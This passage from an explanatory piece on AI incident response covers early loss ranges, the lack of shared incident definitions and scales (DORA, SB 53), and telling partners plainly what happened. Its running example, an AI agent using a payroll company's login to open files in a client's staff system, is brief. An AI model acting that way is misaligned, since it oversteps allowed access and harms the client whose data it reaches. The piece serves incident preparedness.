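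Loss estimates often arrive late because the people who make them want to be right. In the South Korean attacks, one insurer's first count of affected customers was below the legal threshold for reporting, and inspectors later raised the count above it. A finance team should give a range within the first hour, even if it is wide, and responders should use the top of that range. For the payroll company, a range of $0 to $40 million is enough to put the incident at level 4, even if it is embarrassing to give a chief executive such a wide estimate.

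Even a good plan can fail when other organizations' plans define incidents differently. As of July 2025, people who work on AI had no agreed definition of an "incident", according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025), which counts near misses as incidents. The payroll company rated its incident level 4, its highest level, but on the scale that Saeri and colleagues gave their experts, a $2 million loss is "substantial", the middle level of five. The loss is well above DORA's financial threshold, but DORA would apply only if a financial company in the EU had suffered it. Under SB 53, the model's developer would probably have nothing to report.

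Governments haven't settled on a shared scale for AI incidents either. *Trust but Verify*, a November 2026 report on SB 53 by Singer and colleagues for the Carnegie Endowment, lists how to sort information about these incidents among the choices California still has to make. Until there is a shared scale, a company should tell its partners what happened instead of giving them only a severity level. A client who learns at 2:40 a.m. that an AI agent has used the payroll company's login to open files in the client's staff system can cancel that login immediately, without having to ask what "level 4" means.
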